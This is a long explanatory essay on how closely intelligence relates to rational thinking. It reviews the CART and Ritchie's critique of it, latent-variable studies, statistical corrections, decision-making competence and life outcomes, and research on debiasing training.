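These findings suggest that much of the benefit of intelligence comes from knowledge rather than from overriding wrong intuitions. People who learn quickly may practise probability and logic so thoroughly that the right answer comes to mind unprompted, as the answer to 7 × 8 does for most adults. Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, likewise found that people who ended with the correct answer to the bat-and-ball problem had more often started with it than corrected a wrong first answer. This fits a theory based on stored knowledge better than one in which able people are mainly good at suppressing mistakes.

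The findings also seem to contradict the 2008 results, probably because the tasks differed. If able people have good intuitions about statistics, they should be less prone to base-rate neglect even without a warning, but Stanovich and West found no such advantage. Thompson and colleagues showed students the base rate and the stereotype separately before each problem, and on half of the problems told them to answer by the statistics. After a few of these problems, anyone would know that the numbers mattered. Such experiments show that able people can respond quickly to a statistic once they are paying attention to it, but not that they would pay attention to it in an ordinary conversation.

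Good intuitions also need something in the problem to trigger them. The marble problem shows both trays, so a person who is used to thinking in proportions may see immediately that 1 in 10 is a better chance than 8 in 100. Someone who reads only the "lives saved" version of the disease problem has no second version to compare it with. To notice the framing effect, they would have to think of rewording the problem in terms of deaths without being prompted.

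## How closely are intelligence and rational thinking related overall?

Intelligence and rational thinking are quite closely related when researchers combine many tests of rational thinking into one score. These combined scores tend to correlate with intelligence at about .5 to .7, well above the .20 to .35 that Stanovich and West reported for many single tasks. The highest correlation comes from a test that Stanovich and West built with Maggie Toplak, and a critic soon used it against their claim that IQ tests miss rationality.

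### A test of rational thinking

*The Rationality Quotient* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2016) introduced the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which takes up to three hours. Its 20 subtests cover most of the biases psychologists study, along with useful knowledge (such as how interest works) and harmful beliefs (such as superstitions). It also has four questionnaires on thinking dispositions, including one on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), but these don't count towards the total score. A total of 747 people took the full version. According to reading notes on the blog Scattered Thoughts, 350 were paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 were workers on Mechanical Turk.

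Stanovich and colleagues found a correlation of .695 between the CART and a short ability test made up of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie was astonished by the correlation, and in a review of *The Rationality Quotient* he suggested that the book was poorly equipped to challenge intelligence testing (Ritchie, 2017).

The CART and IQ-type tests correlate at .695, so they share about 48% of their variance (.695 × .695 = .483). Ritchie correctly writes that IQ-type tests explain nearly 50% of the variance in the CART, but in the same sentence he says the two share over two thirds. The "two thirds" probably comes from reading the correlation itself as a percentage. The error doesn't undermine his argument, because 48% is still a lot for two things that are supposed to be very different.

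He also expects that a fuller IQ test and better statistics would raise the figure. The ability test was entirely verbal, which could have inflated it, because well-educated people may know both more words and more of the facts in the CART. But verbal knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which a different set of decision problems correlated .61 with a pattern-completion test and .50 with reading comprehension.

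### The correlation in plain odds

Suppose we pick two people at random and find out which of them is more intelligent. How often will that person also be the more rational one? If scores on both tests follow a bell curve together, the answer depends only on the correlation *r*:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

For a correlation of .54, arcsin(.54) is 0.570 radians. Dividing by π gives .18, so the chance is .50 + .18, or 68%.

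| Correlation | Shared variation | Chance that the more intelligent person is also more rational |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| .20 | 4% | 56% |
| .38 | 14% | 62% |
| .54 | 29% | 68% |
| .695 | 48% | 74% |

With a correlation of .20, knowing which of two people is more intelligent is hardly better than a coin toss for guessing which is more rational. With a correlation of .695, it is a good guide but still wrong about one time in four. The same formula gives the chance that someone of above-average intelligence is also above average in rationality. So even if we accept Ritchie's figure of .695, about a quarter of people in the top half for intelligence are in the bottom half for rational thinking.

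Ritchie accepts that the link is strong but not perfect, and that clever people may do stupid things because they are bad at thinking rationally. But he objects to presenting rationality as a major gap in intelligence testing.

### What Stanovich and his colleagues say

Stanovich had already addressed some of these points before the review came out. According to Scattered Thoughts, the book compares rationality with reading comprehension, which correlates .6 to .7 with IQ. Psychologists still find the concept of dyslexia useful for people whose reading falls well below their intelligence. This is a good argument for measuring rationality separately, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the title of Stanovich's earlier book, *What Intelligence Tests Miss*. IQ tests predict reading comprehension so well that nobody would say they miss it.

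Ritchie also wanted to know whether the CART predicts anything important that IQ doesn't, and was baffled that the preface set the question aside. Without such evidence, he argues, psychologists risk the "jangle" fallacy of assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. In *Rationality Quotient* (Hale, 2016), an interview from the previous November, Stanovich says that he and his colleagues wanted to show that rational thinking could be measured in its own right, not to improve on IQ tests or add to their predictions. That's a reasonable aim for a first version of a test, but it doesn't answer Ritchie's question, which other researchers have had to take up.

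Stanovich's best defence in the interview is that the total hides big differences between the subtests.

| What the subtest measures | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Probability, scientific reasoning, reflection versus intuition, financial literacy | About .50 or more |
| Overconfidence | .38 |
| Myside bias in judging arguments | .38 |
| Belief in conspiracies | .34 |
| Resistance to framing | .28 |
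| Working out the expected value of a gamble | .21 |
| Waiting for a larger sum of money | .06 |

Most of the other subtests have correlations between .25 and .50. The reflection subtest, which uses problems like the bat and ball, has the highest correlation. This agrees with the meta-analysis that found cognitive reflection to be mostly general and numerical ability.

Stanovich and colleagues have kept their general position. *Intelligence and Rationality*, the handbook chapter published nearly three years after the review, still describes intelligence and rationality as "less than perfectly correlated". No one disputes that, including Ritchie, but it is a much weaker claim than the near-independence that Stanovich and West reported for myside bias and framing.

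### Why a total correlates more than its parts

A total score can correlate .695 with intelligence even though few of its subtests correlate nearly that strongly. Each subtest score reflects ability, some specific skill or piece of knowledge, and luck. When researchers add up 20 subtests, the effects of specific skills and knowledge and of luck tend to cancel out, while the effect of ability builds up because it contributes a little to nearly every subtest.

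If *k* subtests each correlate *r* with ability and *c* with one another, and all count equally, their total correlates with ability at

*kr* ÷ √(*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*c*)

To illustrate with round numbers, if 20 subtests each correlate .35 with ability and .25 with one another, their total correlates 7 ÷ √115, or .65, with ability.

This removes much of the apparent contradiction between the CART and Stanovich and West's earlier papers. Intelligence can correlate .35 with each task and .65 with the total score in the same group of people. The total-score correlation shows whether bright people are generally more rational, but the single-task correlation is more relevant to whether a bright investor will resist one particular bias, because people face their biases one at a time.

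The CART's result was less of a break with earlier findings than Ritchie's surprise suggests. Burgoyne and colleagues point out that in 1998 Stanovich and West themselves found a correlation of .53 between SAT scores and a composite of rational thinking tasks.

### Burgoyne's latent variables

Burgoyne and colleagues approached the question by estimating latent variables, which leave out most of the measurement error. They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta, only about half of whom had been to college, so ability varied more than it does in the usual student sample. Everyone took ten tests of mental ability and four of rational thinking:

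- the four-card task, in which people check a rule by turning over cards
- conjunction problems like the one about Linda the bank teller
- problems that set a stereotype against a base rate
- diagnostic problems like the one about the virus test

On the diagnostic problems, people who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers. Stanovich and West found the same pattern in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues suspect that the wording confused people, since some problems left out the false-positive rate. The scoring, which was based on distance from the correct answer, may have strengthened the pattern. In one problem, 1% of people have skin cancer and a test is right 99.5% of the time, so a positive result means a 67% chance of cancer. Someone who relies on the test's accuracy but forgets the base rate answers 99.5% and is 32.5 points off, so they score worse than someone who guesses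 50% and is 17 points off.

They left this test out and looked for a common factor behind the other three. The conjunction problems were very strongly related to this factor (a loading of .86, where 1 would be a perfect match), the stereotype problems fairly strongly (.57) and the four-card task weakly (.33). The four-card task was so hard that people solved an average of 0.74 problems out of 10, which left little variation in their scores.

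The rationality factor correlated .54 with general intelligence. When Burgoyne and colleagues fixed the correlation at 1, the model fitted the data much worse, so the two aren't the same thing. After they removed the effect of intelligence, the three rationality tests still shared a common factor, with loadings of .73, .48 and .27. This means "rationality" isn't just intelligence plus the quirks of each test.

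This is good evidence against the view that rationality is just intelligence. It is weaker evidence about rationality in general, because the factor mostly reflects performance on two fairly similar tests. In both, people read a description of someone who fits a stereotype and choose between two statements about that person. Beyond intelligence, the tests could both be measuring a willingness to ignore stereotypes, or just familiarity with that sort of question.

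Some of the stereotype problems don't have a clear right answer. In one, participants read that Kurt works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and they must decide whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse when farmhouses outnumber condos in the sample by about 332 to 1. If you think men like Kurt are 300 times as common among condo dwellers as among farmhouse dwellers, the two answers are about equally likely. Burgoyne and colleagues mention this themselves.

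Study design also affects how closely performance on the conjunction problems is related to ability. Between-subjects versions, in which each participant sees only one of the two statements, have shown no link. Burgoyne's participants saw both statements side by side, and their scores correlated .39 with a pattern-completion test.

### The role of attention control

Burgoyne and colleagues also wanted to know which part of intelligence explains its link with rational thinking. They proposed attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal when an automatic response interferes. In one of their tests, an asterisk flashes on one side of the screen while a letter appears for a tenth of a second on the other. People who can't help glancing at the asterisk miss the letter. In another test, people have to name the ink colour when the word "RED" appears in blue.

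Rationality correlated .56 with fluid intelligence, .49 with attention control and .44 with working memory. When the researchers held attention control constant, working memory had almost no remaining link with rationality (.10, not significant), and the link with fluid intelligence fell to .32. So people with a large working memory may do well on these problems mainly because they are good at resisting tempting answers.

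The result about fluid intelligence is uncertain. In the first analysis, fluid intelligence and attention control correlated at .93, too high to tell them apart. The researchers separated them by dropping the attention test that overlapped most with fluid intelligence, but the correlation was still about .84. When two measures are this strongly correlated, small changes in the choice of tests can change which one appears to explain rational thinking.

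The instructions for the attention tests also state exactly what to resist, so the tests measure how well people can carry out an override, not whether they would start one unprompted. Burgoyne and colleagues make the same distinction. They expect attention control to explain part of what disposition questionnaires seem to predict, but they didn't measure thinking dispositions and haven't tested this.

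### Two corrections

Most of the low correlations come from students taking short tests. Both the student samples and the short tests make a correlation look smaller than it is, and we can estimate by how much.

Students vary less in intelligence than the population does, because universities have already selected them for it. This is range restriction. Height tells you little about who is the best player in a professional basketball team for the same reason, since nearly everyone in it is tall. If the population's standard deviation is *u* times the sample's, the corrected correlation is

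*ru* ÷ √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

In the study by Toplak, West and Stanovich described earlier, an IQ score correlated .41 with rational thinking, and nearly everyone was an undergraduate. Suppose the population varies 1.5 times as much as those students did, as it would if their IQs had a standard deviation of 10 points instead of the usual 15. Then

(.41 × 1.5) ÷ √(1 − .168 + .378) = .615 ÷ 1.10 = .56

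The same correction raises a correlation of .10 only to about .15. Range restriction can reduce a strong correlation to a moderate one, but not easily to a tiny one.

*Associations among the Subtests*, a chapter of the book, describes a shorter version of the CART with 11 of the 20 subtests. It correlated only .50 with ability, less than the full version did. The two versions correlate .97 with each other, so the missing subtests can explain little of the difference. Range restriction may explain more, because the short version was given to 372 university students and the full one to a more mixed group. Correcting for this with *u* at 1.5 raises the correlation from .50 to .65, which covers most of the gap. The two studies also measured ability differently, which may account for some of the gap.

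Unreliable tests are the other problem. The correction works as it did for the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) and maths. An observed .35 between a rationality test with a reliability of .484 and an ability test with one of .90 becomes

.35 ÷ √(.484 × .90) = .35 ÷ .66 = .53

A reliability of .484 is poor but not unusual. Burgoyne's two base-rate tests had reliabilities of .44 and .46.

Stanovich and West maintain that correlations of .20 to .35 leave plenty of room for intelligence and rationality to diverge, even after correcting for both reliability and range. Making those corrections in that order, with the deliberately harsh figures above, raises the correlations to roughly .43 to .68. They are right that this leaves room, because even at .68 the more intelligent of two people is the less rational about a quarter of the time. But correlations this large are too strong for intelligence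 and rationality to be called independent.

The corrections affect some subtests more than others. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) lists reliabilities for several of the CART's subtests, and Stanovich's interview gives correlations for three of these. The last column assumes that the ability test has a reliability of .90.

| Subtest | Observed correlation | Reliability of subtest | Corrected correlation |
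|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | .38 | .55 | .54 |
| Resistance to framing | .28 | .66 | .36 |
| Waiting for a larger sum | .06 | .97 | .06 |

Stanovich gives avoiding overconfidence as a prime example of a skill that has a lot to do with rationality and not so much to do with intelligence. Much of that separation seems to arise because the overconfidence subtest is unreliable. The subtest for waiting, by contrast, is very reliable, and its scores are almost unrelated to intelligence.

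### When there is nothing to correct

Neither correction does much for the between-subjects experiments behind some of the strongest claims of independence. Suppose the framing gap between two versions of a problem shrinks by 8 percentage points for every 10 points of IQ. In a sample of students spanning 20 IQ points it will shrink by 16 points in all, and in a broader sample spanning 40 it will shrink by 32. The rate is the same in both, so testing only students doesn't make the rate look smaller. An unreliable ability test does, but a reliability of .90 would only turn 8 points into about 7. If the gap isn't narrowing at all among students, neither correction can produce a narrowing. (It could still narrow further down the ability range, where there are no students to test.)

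A result near zero is weaker evidence than this suggests, because chance affects the difference between two groups' framing gaps much more than it affects the overall framing gap. Suppose 600 people each see one of two versions of a problem, about half of them choose the gamble, and we compare the framing gap in the more able half with the gap in the less able half. The standard error of the difference between the gaps is about 2 ÷ √600, or 8 percentage points, which is twice the standard error of the overall framing gap. The gaps would have to differ by about 16 points to be statistically significant.

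Now suppose that ability really does halve the bias, from a gap of 30 points to one of 15. A study of 600 people would miss this more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of finding it, researchers would need around 1,400. (Using everyone's exact ability score instead of splitting the sample in half helps somewhat.)

So a single null result from a few hundred students is weak evidence that a bias is unrelated to intelligence. This is less of a problem for the myside experiments, because those on smokers and drinkers had 1,484 students and those on abortion had over 1,200 people. The original claim looks less safe for some of the other biases. When Mandel and colleagues retested outcome bias, for example, it was smaller in more able people.

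### Is rational thinking one trait?

Asking how closely intelligence is related to rationality "overall" assumes that rationality is one thing. Scores on very different mental tests correlate strongly enough to justify talking about general intelligence. It's much less clear that scores on different tests of rational thinking correlate strongly enough to justify talking about general rationality.

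Scattered Thoughts reports that Stanovich and colleagues don't expect rationality to be a single ability, because they think it depends on too many separate skills and pieces of knowledge. If you teach someone to combine a test result with a base rate, for example, there's no reason to expect them to get better at saving money. *Psychometric properties of the short-form CART* (Tillema, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2021) describes an analysis in which the CART's subtests fell into three groups. Seven tests of reasoning and knowledge formed one group, three of the four tests of harmful beliefs formed another, and the third contained only two subtests.

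Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions. Berthet and de Gardelle reviewed 108 studies, with 58,808 participants, that measured 41 biases in individual participants. A few of the studies they discuss support a single factor of rationality, but more support several. In one of the single-factor papers, Erceg, Galić and Bubić call the factor "weak" in the title and attribute it mostly to numeracy and AOT.

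Whether researchers find one general trait can depend on which tests they use and how they define rational thinking. When Berthet and colleagues added four bias tasks to an established set of six decision-making tasks, and made sure that the scores were reliable, they no longer found the general factor that the six tasks had seemed to reveal. Grimm and Richter (2024), in *Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability*, define rational thinking as the ability to suppress quick, heuristic thinking and replace it with systematic thinking. Researchers who use that definition have no reason to test for superstitions or financial knowledge, so they are more likely to find a single trait.

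Two biases might also fail to correlate just because the tests are unreliable. Of the 78 studies in the review that used more than one question per bias, only 14 reported how reliable the scores were. Reported reliability was mostly above .70, the usual standard, but it varied a lot for some well-known biases, from .17 to .85 for framing and from .03 to .76 for sunk costs. A test with a reliability of .03 measures almost nothing but chance, so its scores won't correlate with intelligence, other biases or anything else. Berthet and de Gardelle add that the published figures may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish high ones.

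Tillema and colleagues tested whether the questions within each CART subtest measure one thing. They gave a Dutch translation of the short version to 185 first-year engineering students. All the questions they analysed worked together well enough to rank people on a single trait in only two of the 12 scales (numeracy with probabilities, and conspiracy beliefs). In three others some of the questions did, and in the remaining seven, including the AOT questionnaire, none did.

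Those students may not have been trying very hard. They complained that the test was tedious, and on average 20% of the answers to each question were missing, with more missing towards the end. The researchers counted most missing answers on the reasoning subtests as wrong, which adds noise, and I expect a motivated group would look more consistent. Stanovich and colleagues would also say that a subtest on probability is meant to cover several different skills. Even so, it is hard to treat the CART total as a measure of one trait when many of its parts may not measure one thing either.

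The .695 correlation with intelligence applies only to a particular selection of skills. A version of the test with more probability problems would probably correlate more strongly with IQ, and one with more questions about saving and waiting would probably correlate less strongly.

### Where "weakly related" is accurate

Intelligence is more than weakly related to scores on probability, scientific reasoning, financial literacy and CRT-style problems. People have to learn much of the material in these subtests, and intelligent people learn faster. The relationship is also more than weak for the CART total, and probably for overconfidence once we allow for that subtest's unreliability.

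It is accurate for waiting for a larger sum of money, but that may be partly because impatience isn't always irrational. Someone with rent due on Friday can sensibly prefer $50 now to $70 in a month, however good they are at reasoning. The subtest's scoring, which Scattered Thoughts says relies on interest rates for short-term loans, may not allow for this.

Myside bias is the difficult case. Stanovich, West and Toplak's 2013 review found very little relation between the size of this bias and intelligence, but the same three psychologists report a correlation of .38 on their own test, the CART. Range restriction can't explain the difference, since correcting for it would barely change a correlation near zero. The difference might come from the arguments people were asked to rate. In the experiments on abortion, experts had judged the arguments on each side to be about equally strong, so there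 was little difference in quality for an able reader to spot. If the CART's arguments vary more in quality, able people's ratings will follow quality more closely and their own opinions less closely, even if they are as biased towards those opinions as anyone else. On that reading, intelligence helps people recognise a good argument but doesn't make them any fairer when the arguments on each side are about equally good.

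So the description fits best when people favour their own side and nothing prompts them to do otherwise, as in the car experiment. It may also fit framing when people see only one version of a problem, though the framing studies rule out a moderate effect less firmly.

Scattered Thoughts criticizes the CART on grounds that apply to all the high correlations. Stanovich and colleagues want to measure how people usually think, but most of the questions make it obvious to anyone with some training what they are testing. A person who can apply a rule of probability when a question plainly calls for it may never think of it when reading the news. If so, the CART is closer to a test of maximal performance, like an IQ test, and part of the .695 correlation comes from that similarity. An equivalent total score for uncued thinking would be hard to produce, because between-subjects problems give no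 individual scores to add up.

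## Do thinking dispositions protect people of equal intelligence, and can they be taught?

Among people of equal intelligence, those with better decision skills seem to have slightly fewer bad outcomes in life. The evidence that thinking dispositions protect people is weaker. Training can reduce particular biases for months, but researchers have found little sign that it makes people more careful thinkers in general.

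### Decision skills and bad outcomes

Ritchie wanted to know whether the CART predicts anything important that IQ doesn't. Psychologists have tried to answer the same question about an older test of "decision-making competence", which has six tasks. In one, Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating across four features. Player C scores 5, 4, 3 and 1, an average of 3.25, and player E scores 4, 4, 2 and 4, an average of 3.5, so she should choose E. In another, you have paid $100 towards a $200 ring when a shop across the street offers the same ring for $90. You can't get your $100 back and you still owe another $100, so switching would save you $10, but many people hate to waste the first payment.

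In 2007 the designers of the Adult Decision Making Competence test gave it to 360 adults in Pittsburgh and asked which of 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy, they had experienced in the past ten years. The scoring left out outcomes that couldn't have happened to a given person, so people who never flew got no credit for never missing a flight. Test scores correlated .29 with avoiding bad outcomes, according to the UBC Sauder business school's catalogue entry for the test, *Adult - Decision Making Competence*.

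Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) report in *Decision-Making Competence*, a review of their own and others' work, that the link remained after they controlled for performance on a pattern-completion test, reading comprehension, socio-economic status and demographics. Without the first control, intelligence might explain the link, because scores are also strongly related to performance on that test.

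Money is the most obvious rival explanation. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015) looks at the same 41 outcomes one by one. Of these, 33, including eviction and foreclosure, were less common among people who scored in the top half on the test. But the better decision-makers also tended to be better off (a correlation of .52), and people with little money can lose their homes without making foolish decisions. The researchers allowed for socio-economic status, but they estimated it from which community organisation had recruited each person, so their results probably still count some of the effect of poverty as an effect of poor decisions.

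Imperfect intelligence tests cause the same trouble. Suppose decision skill has no effect of its own on outcomes. It correlates .70 with intelligence, and intelligence correlates .30 with avoiding bad outcomes, so skill and outcomes correlate .70 × .30 = .21. Researchers can't observe intelligence directly, so they control for a test that correlates .75 with it. (All these numbers are invented.) The correlation left between skill and outcomes is

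(.21 − .525 × .225) ÷ √((1 − .525²)(1 − .225²)) = .092 ÷ .83 = .11

Here .525 is the test's correlation with decision skill, and .225 is its correlation with outcomes. The leftover .11 comes from intelligence that the test missed, though it looks like a benefit of decision skill. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues used two ability tests, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Long-term evidence is mixed. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) used data from a study that had followed people from childhood, many of whose fathers had abused drugs or alcohol. Among the 146 who took a youth version of a decision-making competence test at 19 and the adult version at 30, the two scores correlated .50, or .33 after controlling for cognitive ability. Something other than cognitive ability therefore seems to stay fairly stable for over a decade.

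People with higher scores at 19 had less history of delinquency, cannabis use and early sex, and several of these links remained after controlling for ability. For scores at age 30, most of the links were in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant after the same controls. Only about 200 people took the adult test, so a correlation had to reach about .14 to be significant. Much of the behaviour also came years before the test, so these correlations can't show that good decision skills prevented it.

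Fluid intelligence declines as people get older, and older adults do worse than younger adults on problems like Lisa's but better on problems like the ring. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience to worry less about losses. Comparing people of different ages at one time can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations, but the result would be surprising if resisting sunk costs depended mainly on fluid intelligence.

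### Reflection and job performance

Decision-making competence is a skill, so these results don't show that dispositions matter. Cognitive reflection is closer to a disposition, though the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) also measures ability. In *Criterion Validity of Cognitive Reflection for Predicting Job Performance and Training Proficiency*, Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2021) pooled seven results from 1,508 people and found that reflection correlated .36 with job performance after correction for measurement error.

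To find out what reflection adds to intelligence, they combined this figure with two others from earlier meta-analyses. Intelligence correlated .44 with job performance and .53 with reflection. The share of variation in performance that intelligence and reflection explain together is

*R*² = (.44² + .36² − 2 × .44 × .36 × .53) ÷ (1 − .53²) = .216

Intelligence alone explains 19.4% of the variance (.44²), and reflection adds about two percentage points. This raises the correlation from .440 to .465. For success in education and training, the correlation rises only from .620 to .622.

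Even the small gain for job performance depends on the .53 figure. Glöckner and Jekel's data suggested a figure nearer .74. With that figure, the combined prediction would be .443 and the gain would almost disappear. The seven studies used laboratory tasks, work samples and similar measures. None used supervisors' ratings, probably the most common measure of job performance.

### Correcting false news

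Experiments with false news test more directly whether dispositions protect people from being misled. Hutmacher, Appel and colleagues (2024), in *Fluid intelligence but not need for cognition is associated with attitude change*, ran two preregistered experiments, with 355 and 725 people. Some participants read an invented article that blamed an Estonian technology company's financial losses on letting employees choose their own working hours. Later they read a fact-check explaining that the losses came from expired supply contracts. The researchers measured attitudes to flexible working before and after the correction.

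People who did better on a test of logical reasoning changed their attitudes more after reading the correction, but the effects were small (standardised slopes of .15 and .17, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). In the first experiment, the difference between the effect of intelligence on people who read the correction and on a control group just missed statistical significance. In the second, it was significant. Need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy thinking, made no significant difference to how much people changed their minds.

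People who change their attitudes more after a fact-check don't necessarily end up with more accurate ones. Hutmacher and colleagues compared people's final attitudes with those of a control group that had never read the false claim, and intelligence didn't significantly affect the size of the gap. The control group's attitudes aren't a perfect standard of accuracy, though, because the fact-check also contained some good news about the scheme that the control group hadn't read.

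Hutmacher and colleagues describe a similar 2017 result from De keersmaecker and Roets. People read that a young woman had stolen drugs, then learned that this was untrue. Those who scored low on a vocabulary test still thought worse of her, while those who scored high did not.

In both cases the correction told everyone what was wrong, so nobody had to notice the error themselves. Stanovich's model predicts that ability matters most here, and that dispositions matter more when people have to decide for themselves whether to doubt a story. Participants in Hubeny and colleagues' studies had to make that decision, and those who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were better at it. But those studies differed from Hutmacher's in the trait measured as well as the task. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that people with a high need for cognition may even resist corrections because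 they have put more effort into forming their opinions.

### Knowing a rule and using it

Training might teach people a rule, such as ignoring money they can't get back. It might also get them into the habit of applying that rule without a reminder, or make them more inclined to question their first answers in general. A quiz can show whether people know the rule, but only a problem they don't recognise as a test can show whether they have the habit. To detect a general disposition, researchers would need to test people on biases the training didn't cover.

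Just telling people about biases doesn't seem to reduce them much, according to *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a literature review. Training with examples and practice works better. In two experiments reported in *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to watch a 30-minute video or play a detective game for about an hour. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support one's existing beliefs) and the fundamental attribution error. The second covered judging probability by resemblance to a stereotype, assuming that other people think as one does, and anchoring.

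Both the video and the game explained the biases and how to avoid them. The game also had players make decisions likely to reveal the biases, told them how biased they had been, and gave them practice problems. The laboratory sessions were completed by 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second, and about four fifths of them also took a follow-up test online. The table shows how far bias scores fell, in standard deviations.

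| Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, experiment 1 | 1.68 | 1.11 (8 weeks) |
| Video, experiment 1 | 0.69 | 0.66 (8 weeks) |
| Game, experiment 2 | 1.74 | 1.16 (12 weeks) |
| Video, experiment 2 | 1.75 | 1.07 (12 weeks) |

These effects are large, but neither experiment had an untrained group. Everyone took a similar test before the training, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other.

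That comparison also shows that knowing about a bias is different from avoiding it. Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising the biases and telling them apart, scoring 69 out of 100 against 59 in the first experiment. Yet the players' own answers were less biased. The game took twice as long, which may explain part of its advantage, but players didn't learn more about the biases despite the extra time. Practice and feedback probably helped them use what they knew.

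A good explanation can sometimes be enough to teach people to solve a narrow type of problem. Boissin and colleagues briefly explained the solution to the bat-and-ball puzzle, then tested people on similar problems. People often gave the right answer immediately, under time pressure, and the improvement lasted at least two months. This looks more like learning a rule well enough for it to become automatic than like developing a habit of checking answers.

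### A test nobody expected

All these participants knew that researchers were testing their reasoning. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) studied what people do when they don't know they are being tested. Students at a French business school signed up to play the detective game from the first of Morewedge's experiments. In a separate course with different teachers, they also had to solve a business case about a motor-racing team, and nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

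The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The team could race and risk an expensive engine failure, or withdraw and accept a guaranteed loss. The potential rewards favoured racing, and a graph of past engine failures showed no clear pattern with temperature. Only students who compared this graph with a second one showing races without failures could see that the engine would almost certainly fail in that day's cold weather.

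Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. That is a relative reduction of about 19%, although the paper's abstract says 29%. The trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 versus 2.07), but not significantly more against it. By contrast, Perkins's course in finding reasons against one's own position increased the number of arguments people gave for the other side. Sellier and colleagues warn that the students may have written their arguments to justify a choice they had already made.

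Students weren't randomly assigned to train before or after the case. The order depended on their training dates, and more careful students may have signed up for earlier sessions. To check this, Sellier and colleagues compared only students who had trained within three days before or after the case. The gap was larger in this group (48.0% against 72.7%), which makes it less likely that differences between early and late trainees explain the result.

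There are other reasons for caution:

- The analysis wasn't preregistered.
- Withdrawing was both the right answer and the cautious one, so training that simply made students more timid would have looked like a success. Sellier and colleagues found that lower confidence didn't explain the effect, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would have been a better test.
- Only 57 students had trained more than six weeks before the case, and 63.2% of them chose to race. By a rough calculation, that isn't clearly different from the untrained group's 72.2%, so the field evidence that the benefit lasts is thin.

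The study supports the claim that training helps people of similar ability, but it doesn't establish that ability makes no difference. Training significantly predicted students' choice, while their grades, CRT scores and scores on the GMAT, a business school admission test, did not. The GMAT estimate is imprecise, though, and taken at face value it implies that scoring 100 points higher reduced the odds of racing by about 55%, nearly as much as training did in the same analysis. The students also had similar abilities, since they had all got into the same school.

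### Larger reviews and longer courses

The average benefit of training is smaller than Morewedge's figures suggest. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. Training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups, so the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and there were some signs that researchers had left unsuccessful trials unpublished.

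Morewedge and colleagues compared people with their own earlier scores, while the review compared trained people with untrained ones, so their figures aren't directly comparable. The racing study also had an untrained group, and converting its result to the review's scale gives an effect of about 0.33, close to the review's average.

A whole course may do more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 American undergraduates, comparing those in a critical thinking class with those in other philosophy classes. The class taught five rules:

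- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones.
- Ignore costs you can't recover.
- Consider what else you could do with the same resources.
- Don't expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out.

The teaching method closely matches the distinction between learning a rule and using it. Students first met each rule in an easy case and committed to it. For example, nearly everyone agrees that getting spots the day after eating chocolate doesn't prove that chocolate causes them. For the rest of the semester, students practised recognising the rule in harder cases, such as whether capital punishment deters crime. When they missed it, the teacher reminded them of the easy case.

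Students in the class showed much less bias on the first four rules than the other students did. On questions the students hadn't seen before, the differences were above 0.80 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months. The class made no difference to the gambler's fallacy, the error the fifth rule warns against.

This benefit lasted much longer than those most training studies report. But the students were in existing classes rather than randomly assigned, so those who took critical thinking may have differed in how much they wanted to reason well. They also answered a reasoning survey, which prompts more careful thought than a conversation about capital punishment does. The course probably made the rules easier to recognise in new problems, but the survey can't show how often students use them in daily life.

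### Biases people weren't taught about

Morewedge's first experiment also tested whether training people on some kinds of confirmation bias reduces other kinds. It measured six kinds, and the game taught three of them. Eight weeks later, players' bias had fallen by 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught kinds and 0.24 on the taught ones, though the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for starting scores.

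The benefit lasted longer on problems the game didn't teach, which is odd. Without an untrained group, we can't rule out that some problems became easier with repetition. The two papers on the game also differ on what it taught. The untaught kinds listed by Morewedge and colleagues include a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1968, but Sellier and colleagues describe Wason's four-card task from that year as part of the training. If Sellier and colleagues are right, the game taught one of the three kinds listed as untaught.

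Even at face value, the result shows only that people resisted new forms of the same bias, not that they resisted other biases. The racing case showed the same thing in a more realistic setting. Morewedge and colleagues had developed a test for anchoring for their second experiment and could have given it to people who trained on confirmation bias, but they don't report doing so.

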